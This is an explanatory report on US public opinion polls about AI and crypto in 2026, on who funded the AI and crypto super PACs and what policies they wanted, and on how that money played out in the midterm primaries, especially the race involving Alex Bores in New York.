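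People's views of AI also depended on which use or effect they were asked about. In the Fox News poll, majorities thought it mostly hurt privacy (63 per cent) and job creation (56 per cent). But when Fox News asked about "your life", the largest group, 43 per cent, said AI didn't make much difference. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first survey, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. A candidate running against AI would therefore find more agreement on jobs or privacy than on the technology as a whole.

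The Fox News and Annenberg polls asked different questions about AI and American competitiveness or China, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the Fox News poll, 38 per cent of voters thought that AI helped American competitiveness and 32 per cent thought that it hurt it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's August report lists 5 per cent as expecting a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China" and 43 per cent a negative one, but that label misdescribes the question. The centre's first report, in May, shows that the question was about "relations between the United States and China". Someone who thought AI would help the United States to pull ahead could well expect relations to get worse.

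### How much regulation people want

In two surveys, Annenberg asked adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The answers are easier to interpret than Politico's combined figure for strict regulations and broad principles, because they show whether people want more or less regulation, though not how much. In the first survey 65 per cent said "too little", and in the second 68 per cent did. Only 8 per cent said "too much" each time. Among Republicans, whose party leaders generally favoured light rules, 53 per cent said "too little" in the first survey and 58 per cent in the second.

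Many people who expect AI to benefit the country still want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first survey, 43 per cent of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country thought the government had done too little. That group had only 84 people, so the margin of error is about 14 points, but the figure was similar, at 47 per cent, among people who expected a somewhat positive effect. Among people who expected a very negative effect, it was 83 per cent.

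Surveys in the autumn found similar opinions. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll, which found that most voters wanted the government to write new regulations and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough. In AP-NORC's September survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents could rate both goals as important, so these figures don't show what they would give up for control.

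Forced-choice questions produce very different results depending on how they describe the options. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that would manage AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 per cent and strict regulation for 33 per cent, while 23 per cent were not sure. Excluding the unsure group, the split was about 57 to 43 in favour of caution. Most voters favour a careful approach, but many hesitate when it comes with "strict government regulations" and a possible Chinese lead.

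Politico's result on who should make the rules fits the other evidence better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in its first survey that 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 per cent wanted the states to. The remaining 33 per cent were not sure, a larger share than for almost any other question about AI in that survey. This suggests that many Americans have no settled view on an issue the AI industry was spending so much money on.

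### Crypto

Older surveys on crypto are close to Politico's findings. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 63 per cent of adults had little or no confidence that the available ways of investing in, trading or using crypto were reliable and safe. In June 2025, Gallup found that 14 per cent owned crypto and 60 per cent had no interest in ever buying it. Politico similarly found that more than half had never bought crypto and wouldn't consider it, so its sample doesn't look unusual on this subject.

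In the Politico poll, 45 per cent thought crypto was not worth the risk. Pew's figure was higher, at 63 per cent, but the questions differ. A person may doubt that a trading platform is safe and still think the possible returns justify a small bet. Neither the Pew nor the Gallup figures show what people thought Congress should do about crypto in 2026.

### Why "too fast" ranges from 44 to 64 per cent

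Chance can explain only a small part of the 20-point gap between Politico's poll and AP-NORC's. If each poll has a realistic margin of error of about 3 points, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 4 points.

News about AI in the five months between the Politico and AP-NORC surveys does not easily explain their different results. By the time AP-NORC did its interviews, leaders of some AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders noted, and Trump was resisting one. But Pew had already found 63 per cent in February, and the Economist and YouGov found 71 per cent in May. For events to explain these figures, they would have had to push opinion down from 63 to 44 per cent between February and April, then up to 71 per cent by May.

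The best way to detect a real change in opinion is to repeat a question with the same wording. The Annenberg centre improved on this by interviewing mostly the same people twice, with 1,241 taking part in both surveys. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 2.4. Both changes were small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, which is too large a change to be chance. The surveys could therefore detect a large shift in opinion, but they did not find one on AI in general.

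Although the totals were stable, some people became more hopeful about AI's effect on the country and others became less so, and these changes roughly cancelled out. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else.

The second Annenberg survey ended on 19 July, so it can't rule out a rise in worry during August and September. Gallup (2026), which has asked the same questions with Bentley University for several years, found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. To test whether the autumn's events changed answers to the speed question, a pollster would need to have asked it in the same words in spring and in late September.

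"Don't know" answers could account for more of the gap. When a survey offers "not sure" as an answer, as Pew's did, some people choose it who would otherwise have picked a side. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 per cent, so almost nobody gave any other response. Politico's article didn't give the share who were unsure about AI's speed, but about a quarter of its respondents took neither side on risks and benefits. If a quarter also had no opinion on speed, then 59 per cent of the rest thought AI was developing too quickly. That is fairly close to the equivalent figure for AP-NORC, 65 per cent, but Pew's is 75 per cent. To match Pew, about 41 per cent of Politico's respondents would have to have had no opinion, which seems too many.

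Whether a poll surveyed adults or voters matters less. Politico, Pew and AP-NORC all surveyed adults, so this can't explain the differences among them. It does help explain the result of the September poll for Bores's organisation, which covered registered voters. In Politico's poll, Harris and Trump voters were more worried than other respondents, and their average of between 47 and 48 per cent is close to the half in the Bores poll.

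The type of panel doesn't explain much by itself either. Both probability panels gave figures in the low sixties, while YouGov's opt-in panel gave 71 per cent and Politico's poll gave 44, so opt-in samples evidently don't all err in the same direction. But companies recruit and screen their panel members differently, and Politico's figures were lower on speed, risks and jobs alike. The cause may therefore include something that affected the whole survey, such as who was on the panel or how easily people could answer "don't know", as well as the wording of individual questions.

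Two experiments could separate these explanations. In the first, a pollster would offer a "not sure" option to a random half of the respondents in one survey, then compare the two halves' answers. AP-NORC already does something similar to check whether the order of answers matters, reversing the options for half its respondents when it asks whether the country is heading in the right direction. In the second, a pollster would put the same questions, with the same answer options, to an opt-in panel and a probability panel in the same week. Repeating the existing polls wouldn't separate the explanations, because each pollster would use its own wording and panel again.

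Until someone does that, the two probability panels deserve the most weight on the speed of AI. They asked differently worded questions seven months apart, and their results differed by one point. An outlet that cited Politico's poll as showing that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast misreported the poll, though most Americans probably did think so.

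## Who paid for the AI and crypto super PACs, and what did they want?

Most of the disclosed money behind the AI and crypto super PACs came from a few donors. Four people gave about 99 per cent of what Leading the Future's committees had raised by December 2026, and three companies gave more than 90 per cent of Fairshake's funds for the midterms. The Public First Action network had a wider set of donors, but most of its money came through a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

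All three networks have an arm for each party and a linked nonprofit.

| Network | What it wants | Democratic arm | Republican arm | Linked nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national AI rules in place of state laws | Think Big | American Mission | Build American AI |
| Public First Action network | Stricter AI rules | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | Public First Action |
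| Fairshake | Rules that suit the crypto industry | Protect Progress | Defend American Jobs | Cedar Innovation Foundation, which denies any formal connection |

### Fairshake and the 2024 campaign

Crypto companies and investors launched Fairshake in late 2023. Its main donors are the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payment technology company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in both crypto and AI. Cryptonewz (2024) reported that the Fairshake network raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections.

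Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who was sceptical of crypto and, as chair of the Senate Banking Committee, could hold up bills the industry wanted. One of Fairshake's affiliates spent more than $40 million to defeat him, roughly a fifth of the network's funds, and he lost. Trump won Ohio by 11 points in the same election, so Brown might well have lost without any crypto money. But other politicians could see that the industry might spend heavily against them too if they opposed it.

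*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted, and to help allies and potential allies in both parties. This strategy does not require voters to care about crypto. White recounts an exchange between Coinbase employees and Chris Lehane, a political consultant and Coinbase board member who helped set up Fairshake. When the employees questioned whether a bloc of crypto voters existed, Lehane told them they would simply invent one. The employees' doubts were reasonable, given how few of Politico's respondents said crypto would affect their vote.

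By 4 November 2024, the day before that year's election, Fairshake already had $78 million ready for 2026. According to Citation Needed's *FairShake*, a page in White's tracker of political spending by technology companies, the network had raised $147.1 million for the midterms by 6 December 2026 and spent $154.5 million, using money left over from 2024 to cover the difference. Coinbase gave $64.3 million (including 236 bitcoins worth $23 million), Ripple gave $48.5 million and Andreessen Horowitz gave $24 million. Fairshake still had $67.4 million after the election.

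Fairshake, which describes itself as nonpartisan, spent $74.8 million supporting Republicans and $30.5 million supporting Democrats. It also spent $35.7 million opposing Democrats and opposed one independent, but it spent nothing opposing Republicans.

Its donors most wanted Congress to pass the CLARITY Act, a bill to settle which regulator oversees which crypto assets. The bill would move much of the oversight from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had sued Coinbase and Ripple, to the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

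### Leading the Future's founders and funds

The AI investors who launched Leading the Future in August 2025 hoped to repeat Fairshake's success, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. They also hired some of the same people, including Josh Vlasto, a longtime Fairshake adviser and spokesman who co-leads Leading the Future. Lehane, by then an OpenAI executive, was also among the people behind it, according to White. Andreessen Horowitz funds both networks.

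Leading the Future's total funding is harder to establish. Fortune (2025) called it a $100 million network at its launch. A super PAC can count unpaid pledges in the total it announces, but it must report what it actually receives to the FEC. The network's lead committee reported receipts of $50.3 million to the FEC for 15 August to 31 December 2025, about half of the announced sum.

Nearly all of this came in four gifts of $12.5 million each. NOTUS lists the donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna Brockman. OpenAI is not among the disclosed donors, although press reports often link the network to the company.

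Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, calculated from FEC records that the lead committee had raised $75.1 million by 31 March. Citation Needed reported the same total in early December, so the committee appears to have received almost nothing after the spring.

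A few donors gave directly to the network's arms. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission. These gifts bring the network's disclosed total to just under $76 million. Citation Needed gives a combined figure of $80.8 million, but that seems to include $5 million twice, because Leading the Future passed that money to Think Big.

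Much larger totals have also been reported. The group says it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The Washington Times reproduces a Wikipedia passage that puts the total above $140 million. The group may be counting pledges, or gifts to its nonprofit, neither of which would appear in the super PAC's filings.

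Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, attributes the $125 million to FEC filings, probably mistakenly. The Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the FEC reaches the same sum by adding $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz to $50 million from their firm. Election law attributes a partnership's gift to both the partnership and its partners, so the same $50 million can appear twice in the records.

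The committee's bank balance also supports the lower figure. By Koltai's count, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November. If it had taken in $125 million, it would have had about $73 million left. But the whole network reported $34 million in cash in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

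### The case for one rulebook

The lead committee raises the money, and other committees buy the advertisements. By early November it had transferred $20 million to Think Big and $20 million to American Mission. In almost identical mission statements on their websites, they promise to support candidates with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and oppose those without one. Late in the campaign, the network added a fourth committee, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. Transformer's *Building the Future* shows that the committee spent $2.5 million, all of it for one Republican senator, Darline Graham of South Carolina.

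The nonprofit Build American AI tries to influence public opinion. It received $5 million from Leading the Future in 2025 and doesn't disclose its other donors. It campaigns for a "uniform national approach", a phrase quoted in Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. The complaint cites a Wired report that the group also paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry.

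According to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the industry argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. Small companies would find it especially hard to comply with 50 laws, and even supporters of strict regulation might prefer one good national law. The argument does not settle how strict that law should be.

Vlasto told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the group's candidates would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework". The three Democrats it had just endorsed all said that AI needed regulation. But the Campaign Legal Center says the donors want AI to stay largely unregulated. Leading the Future's choice of targets gives some support to the centre's view. By early December it had spent $8.2 million against candidates, all of it opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety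 law.

The need for a new law also explains why Leading the Future supports both parties. Preemption requires an act of Congress, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party has had for years. If Congress doesn't act, the state laws remain in force. Fairshake also needed votes from both parties to pass the CLARITY Act. The Public First Action network needs Congress to act to get strict national rules, but it can protect the existing state laws by helping to stop a preemption bill.

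### Anthropic and the Public First Action network

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead the network's Democratic and Republican super PACs. A third super PAC, Public First PAC, works with both parties. All three take money from the nonprofit Public First Action.

Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC on 4 May 2026, the day after Politico published its poll. Baeza Garcia reported the gift in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Five other Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.15 million. Together with Amodei, they supplied nearly two-thirds of the $4.9 million listed for the committee by 22 October in Citation Needed's *Public First*. Employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for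 the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic's own money went to the nonprofit. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. News organisations widely assumed the money would pay for election advertising. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred that use. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

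In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and this time stated publicly the condition that Public First Action may not use either gift to try to influence an election at any level of government. Calling the network's advertisements "Anthropic-funded" is therefore inaccurate if it refers to the company, though Anthropic's employees helped pay for them.

The restriction only partly separates Anthropic from the campaign. A nonprofit like Public First Action cannot make election work its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost that much of its other donors' money on elections and still comply. Without Anthropic's gifts, it would have had to find education money elsewhere or campaign less.

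The education work can also come close to campaigning. Transformer describes an advertisement in which Public First Action said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards", but didn't tell them how to vote.

Nobody outside the network can say who provided most of the nonprofit's money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. If that and the $80 million total are right, other donors had given about $60 million by the end of June. With the July gift, the total would be at least $100 million, and Anthropic's share would be no more than about two-fifths. Citation Needed calls Anthropic the network's chief funder. The company may well be the largest single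 donor, but the published figures don't show that it supplied most of the money.

By Koltai's count, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC by early November. In April, Transformer had asked whether the network was a "paper tiger", because it had disclosed only $3.48 million in election spending. By 22 October it had disclosed $23.3 million, more than half of it in support of Bores. Leading the Future had spent more, $37.6 million by 6 December, but the contest was much less one-sided than it had looked in the spring.

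The $40 million also makes the industry's election spending harder to estimate. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. It lists Anthropic among the donors, so the total appears to include money that could not legally be used to elect anyone.

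### What Anthropic wanted

In February, Anthropic said that Public First Action would work with politicians who shared four priorities:

- requiring AI companies to be open about how they manage risks
- a robust federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- regulation aimed at the nearest serious dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks

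By July the company was saying that transparency was no longer enough, and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, impose fines and ultimately slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

The stricter rules that did well in Politico's matchup therefore had a leading AI company's money behind them too, at least for public education.

Anthropic says that its priorities are not for its own benefit, since they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also says that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Critics suspect that the policies would help its business. They have a point about chip export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The effect of safety rules is harder to judge, because they would cost Anthropic money, but perhaps less than they would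 cost a rival that now does less testing. Both Anthropic and the investors behind Leading the Future could benefit from the policies they support and also sincerely believe in them.

### Advertisements that leave out the industry

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for and against midterm candidates. Many of the AI networks' advertisements didn't mention AI. Leading the Future's donors paid for messages both for and against MAGA. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

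The Public First Action network did the same in Texas. Its Republican arm advertised for Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm for Colin Allred, and each matched its stance on Trump to its audience. Neither advertisement mentioned AI. Fairshake had set this pattern with advertisements that typically don't mention crypto.

An advertiser that wants a candidate to win has good reason to talk about whatever voters in that primary care about most. Leading the Future has a further reason to do so, because many voters dislike its cause. The candidate is still likely to find out who paid for several hundred thousand dollars' worth of advertising, and may remember it when a bill comes up. The group can therefore gain an ally in Congress without persuading the public of anything about AI.

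The Public First Action network's super PACs often left AI out when they had to win votes, which is more surprising because polls suggest that most people agree with the network on AI. Carson has argued that his side needs less money because of that agreement. The super PACs most likely expected opinions about Trump to move more votes than opinions about AI, which would fit the low priority voters give technology issues. They may also have been copying a method that had worked for Fairshake.

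### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's arms also made it hard to see whom they were paying. The Intercept found that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported spending $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants.

The Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC about the same two companies on 5 May, when the sums were much smaller. According to the complaint, both were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. About 95 per cent of each super PAC's spending had gone to its company, for services ranging from television advertising and text messages to consulting and banking fees. The only other client the centre could find for Summit Ridge was a Florida state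 committee that Leading the Future also funded.

Super PACs must report whom they pay, but they can normally name only the firm they hired, not its subcontractors. The centre argues that this doesn't apply here because the Delaware companies were extensions of the super PACs, with no independent business, and that the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the centre, suggested to The Intercept that some of those firms may not want the public to know they worked for the network.

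The complaint is about who received the money, since the donors' names are public. The recipients matter partly because super PACs are banned from coordinating with candidates. If a super PAC and a candidate use the same advertising firm, that firm could pass the campaign's plans to the super PAC, and outsiders can spot the overlap only if both report the firm's name.

Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The published evidence doesn't prove they were illegal. A new company with a single client can be a genuine business. Only an investigation could establish who controlled these two companies and what they did with the money, and the FEC lacked the quorum to open one.

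### Smaller groups

Meta focused on state elections. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reported in February that the company had put $65 million into two committees. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, $45 million went to the American Technology Excellence Project, a national group, and $20 million to a committee for California. Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation* says the national group aims to fight "onerous" AI regulation by electing state candidates from both parties. If Congress doesn't override state AI laws, a company can still use state elections to try to stop those laws from passing.

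Meta also supported committees for state races in Texas and Illinois. By about late June, its committees had spent only $1.9 million, and the two largest were dormant. Most of its $65 million was still unspent, so adding the full amount to other groups' election spending would give a misleading total.

Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organisers with support from technology workers, campaigns for stricter AI safety regulation and workers' rights. In the middle of the year it had nearly $400,000, about one-eightieth of what Leading the Future held. It commissioned a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew that an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance had an obvious interest in that result, and the question told respondents about the super PAC's help, which most voters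 would not know about.

Two crypto committees outside Fairshake had substantial funds. Digital Freedom Fund had raised $22.4 million by 31 March, according to Americans for Financial Reform, which recorded no election spending by the group. Fellowship PAC announced in September 2025 that it had more than $100 million in commitments to support "pro-innovation, pro-crypto candidates", according to a press release reproduced in White's *Tagged #Tech Influence Watch*. It had raised $11 million by the end of March. A smaller committee, First Principles Digital, works to elect Republicans who favour crypto. It had raised $1.1 million by June, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

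Fellowship PAC and Leading the Future each announced $100 million or more when they launched, but reported much less to the FEC. Donors may have planned to pay in instalments. A large announcement can also be useful in itself, because politicians deciding whether to sponsor an AI or crypto bill have to consider what a group might spend without knowing how much of the promised money will arrive.

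## What did the money do in the primaries?

North Carolina, Texas and Illinois had already held their primaries when Politico published its poll on 3 May. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported in April that the AI groups had won nearly all the races they had put money into. Several of their winning candidates, however, had needed little help.

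### Texas and North Carolina

Texas and North Carolina held their primaries on 3 March. American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas, and $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st district. All three won. Gober and Steinmann, who both had Trump's endorsement, each got more than half the vote, which Texas requires to avoid a run-off between the top two candidates. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* takes this as proof that their races "were never close". Buckhout won by five points.

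The Public First Action network picked harder races. Its Democratic arm spent $1.62 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who narrowly won her primary. The network's three Texas candidates, the Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer and the Democrat Colin Allred, all faced run-offs after Politico's poll came out. They presumably won, because CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported in July that every candidate the network had backed except Alex Bores in New York had won.

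Transformer argued that Leading the Future was backing near-certain winners, which made it look powerful, while its rival gave up the chance of a landslide to spend where the money might change the result. On that reading, Foushee's race is better evidence of the power of money than all three of Leading the Future's victories, though even a narrow win doesn't prove that the $1.62 million made the difference.

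These results can't show how voters felt about AI money, because few voters could have learned of it from the committees' names or advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven Texas congressional candidates who together received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs.

### Illinois

Two weeks later, on 17 March, the crypto industry suffered its worst defeat of the primaries. Fairshake spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor of Illinois, in the Democratic Senate primary, but she won comfortably. It also spent about $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had supported bills to regulate both AI and crypto and who still won the primary for a House seat in Chicago. Fairshake had not lost any primaries in 2024, according to The American Prospect (2026).

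White's *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective* puts the industry's total in the state at $14.2 million, of which $12.8 million went to opposing winners or supporting their opponents. Most of the rest went toward outcomes that were already likely. For instance, Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, who had been polling third for another House seat and finished third with 12 per cent.

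Stratton also had a rich ally in Governor JB Pritzker. He supported a super PAC created for the campaign, which raised about $12 million, including $5 million from him, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. That was slightly more than the $10 million behind Fairshake's attacks. Stratton's win shows that $10 million could not beat a well-funded candidate with a popular governor's support. It is not clear evidence of a revolt against crypto money, because the result doesn't show whether voters knew or cared where the $10 million came from.

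The AI groups won one race and lost one. By the final week, Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman, and $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Bean won, and Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner.

Neither result is strong evidence of the effect of AI money. Bean was already ahead in the polls, and a group linked to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, spent $3.9 million on the same side, more than three times as much as Think Big. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported that another AIPAC-linked group spent nearly $4.4 million supporting Miller against Jackson, while the Public First Action network's Democratic arm spent about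 $1 million attacking Jackson. The same two AI networks were by then also on opposite sides in New York, where the vote was still three months away.

Meta did no better in elections to the state legislature. Its committee spent about $750,000 on four candidates, and only one won.

Some opponents made an issue of the industries' money in Illinois, but the advertisements were mostly about standing up to Trump. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told Brown that people were wary of the technology "but they don't know what to think yet". Politico's poll, conducted a month later, similarly found more worry than enthusiasm, and a large group with no opinion.

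### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

After the poll came out, the race that drew the most AI money was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, which has the highest income per head of any congressional district. Bores, a 35-year-old state legislator and former data scientist at the software company Palantir, had entered the primary in October 2025. AI investors took an interest in him because he and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had sponsored a state law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

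The law applies only to the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* describes its main requirements:

- Every year, each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses risks, deals with threats to safety and complies with national and international standards.
- A company must disclose a serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it.
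- The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements.

Bores and Gounardes wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. They reduced these to $1 million and $3 million, closer to the penalties in a similar California law. CNBC reports that Governor Kathy Hochul also pressed legislators to weaken the reporting requirements before she signed the law in December 2025. Bores's team called the law a "first step".

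In November 2025, before Hochul had signed the bill, Leading the Future announced that it would target Bores. It later supported the final, weaker law but, according to CNBC, kept fighting Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. That position is consistent, but it would have been hard to explain in a 30-second advertisement. The bill was also popular, with 84 per cent of New Yorkers supporting it in a June 2025 poll.

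One early advertisement did address the subject, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Leading the Future, a network whose donors include one of Palantir's founders, also criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir. The company is unpopular among Democrats because it has helped the government enforce immigration law. Bores says he quit over that work.

### Counting the money in New York

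Published totals for spending on the race range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million, mainly because they cover different groups. In every total, the attacks on Bores come to about $8 million, all from Leading the Future through Think Big. The totals differ in how much spending in support of Bores they include. That support came from three main committees. The first, Jobs and Democracy PAC, belongs to the Public First Action network. The second, Dream NYC, began with a large donation from an Anthropic employee, according to *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026). The third, You Can Push Back, spent $3.3 million and was set up by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple and an investor in Anthropic.

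| Total | Source | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Only the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First Action |
| More than $23 million | WYSU | Groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic |
| $27 million to $27.8 million | Rogelberg, Nguyen | Leading the Future and all the large pro-Bores committees, including Larsen's |
| More than $29 million | WYSU | All AI and technology groups |

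*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The two lowest totals differ by $1.7 million, which is probably Dream NYC's spending. Larsen's $3.3 million would then bring the sum to about $26 million, which matches Politico's count of $18 million for Bores and $8 million against, as cited in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). The higher totals include at least another million dollars of support that the published breakdowns don't fully explain.

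Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores when the Public First Action network put in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), published on 19 February. That contradicts Leading the Future's claim to The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. Most of the money for Bores arrived after early June, when a snapshot of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million for him and $4.17 million against him. By election day, spending for him had more than tripled and spending against him had roughly doubled.

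### Micah Lasher's win

Micah Lasher, who like Bores is a state legislator and supports AI regulation, won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, took 11 per cent, Nina Schwalbe 7, and George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump, 6. *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026) reported 40,106 votes for Lasher and 35,822 for Bores shortly before midnight. Those figures imply about 103,000 votes in all, so the AI and crypto money came to roughly $270 per vote.

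Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, a tougher position than most Democrats took. No AI group spent heavily for or against him. His outside support came from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York and his former boss, who put in $10 million. Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him.

On the night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them when it came to protecting children. He had already used the subject against Bores. At a debate a few weeks before the vote, Lasher complained that Bores talked about the money against him but not about the money from Anthropic and "a crypto billionaire" on his side, as Fortune (2026) reported. Schlossberg called Bores's approach to regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies. (Anthropic had in fact barred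 the use of its corporate gift for elections, though some of its employees had paid for the campaign.)

Politico had suggested in May that AI money might embarrass the candidates who received it. In New York it embarrassed Bores, the candidate who wanted strict rules. Nguyen reports that Politico also linked Larsen's committee to a set of new social media accounts praising Bores, which gave Schlossberg another reason to complain about Bores's backers. The committee declined to comment.

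### Did the attacks beat Bores?

Bores lost to Lasher by about 4,300 votes after a network spent $8 million against him, and City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners. If about 2,150 of Lasher's voters, or 2 per cent of everyone who voted, had chosen Bores instead, the race would have been a tie. A long campaign of negative advertising could plausibly have changed that many votes.

But this explanation leaves out Bores's supporters in the AI and crypto industries, who spent more than twice as much as his attackers. AI money as a whole could have made him lose only if each dollar of attacks did more than twice as much damage as a dollar of support did good. This is possible, since the attacks started earlier and most of the support came in June, when many voters may already have decided. Adding Bloomberg's $10 million to the attacks brings the totals to about $18 million against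 Bores and $19 million for him, and the vote was nearly even too.

Leading the Future didn't claim credit for Bores's defeat. When Axios asked about it for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, said only that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework for AI. The best evidence of whether the attacks worked would come from comparing voters who received them with similar voters who didn't. A super PAC can collect this evidence itself by leaving randomly chosen households off its mailing list and polling both groups afterwards.

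### Did the attacks make him known?

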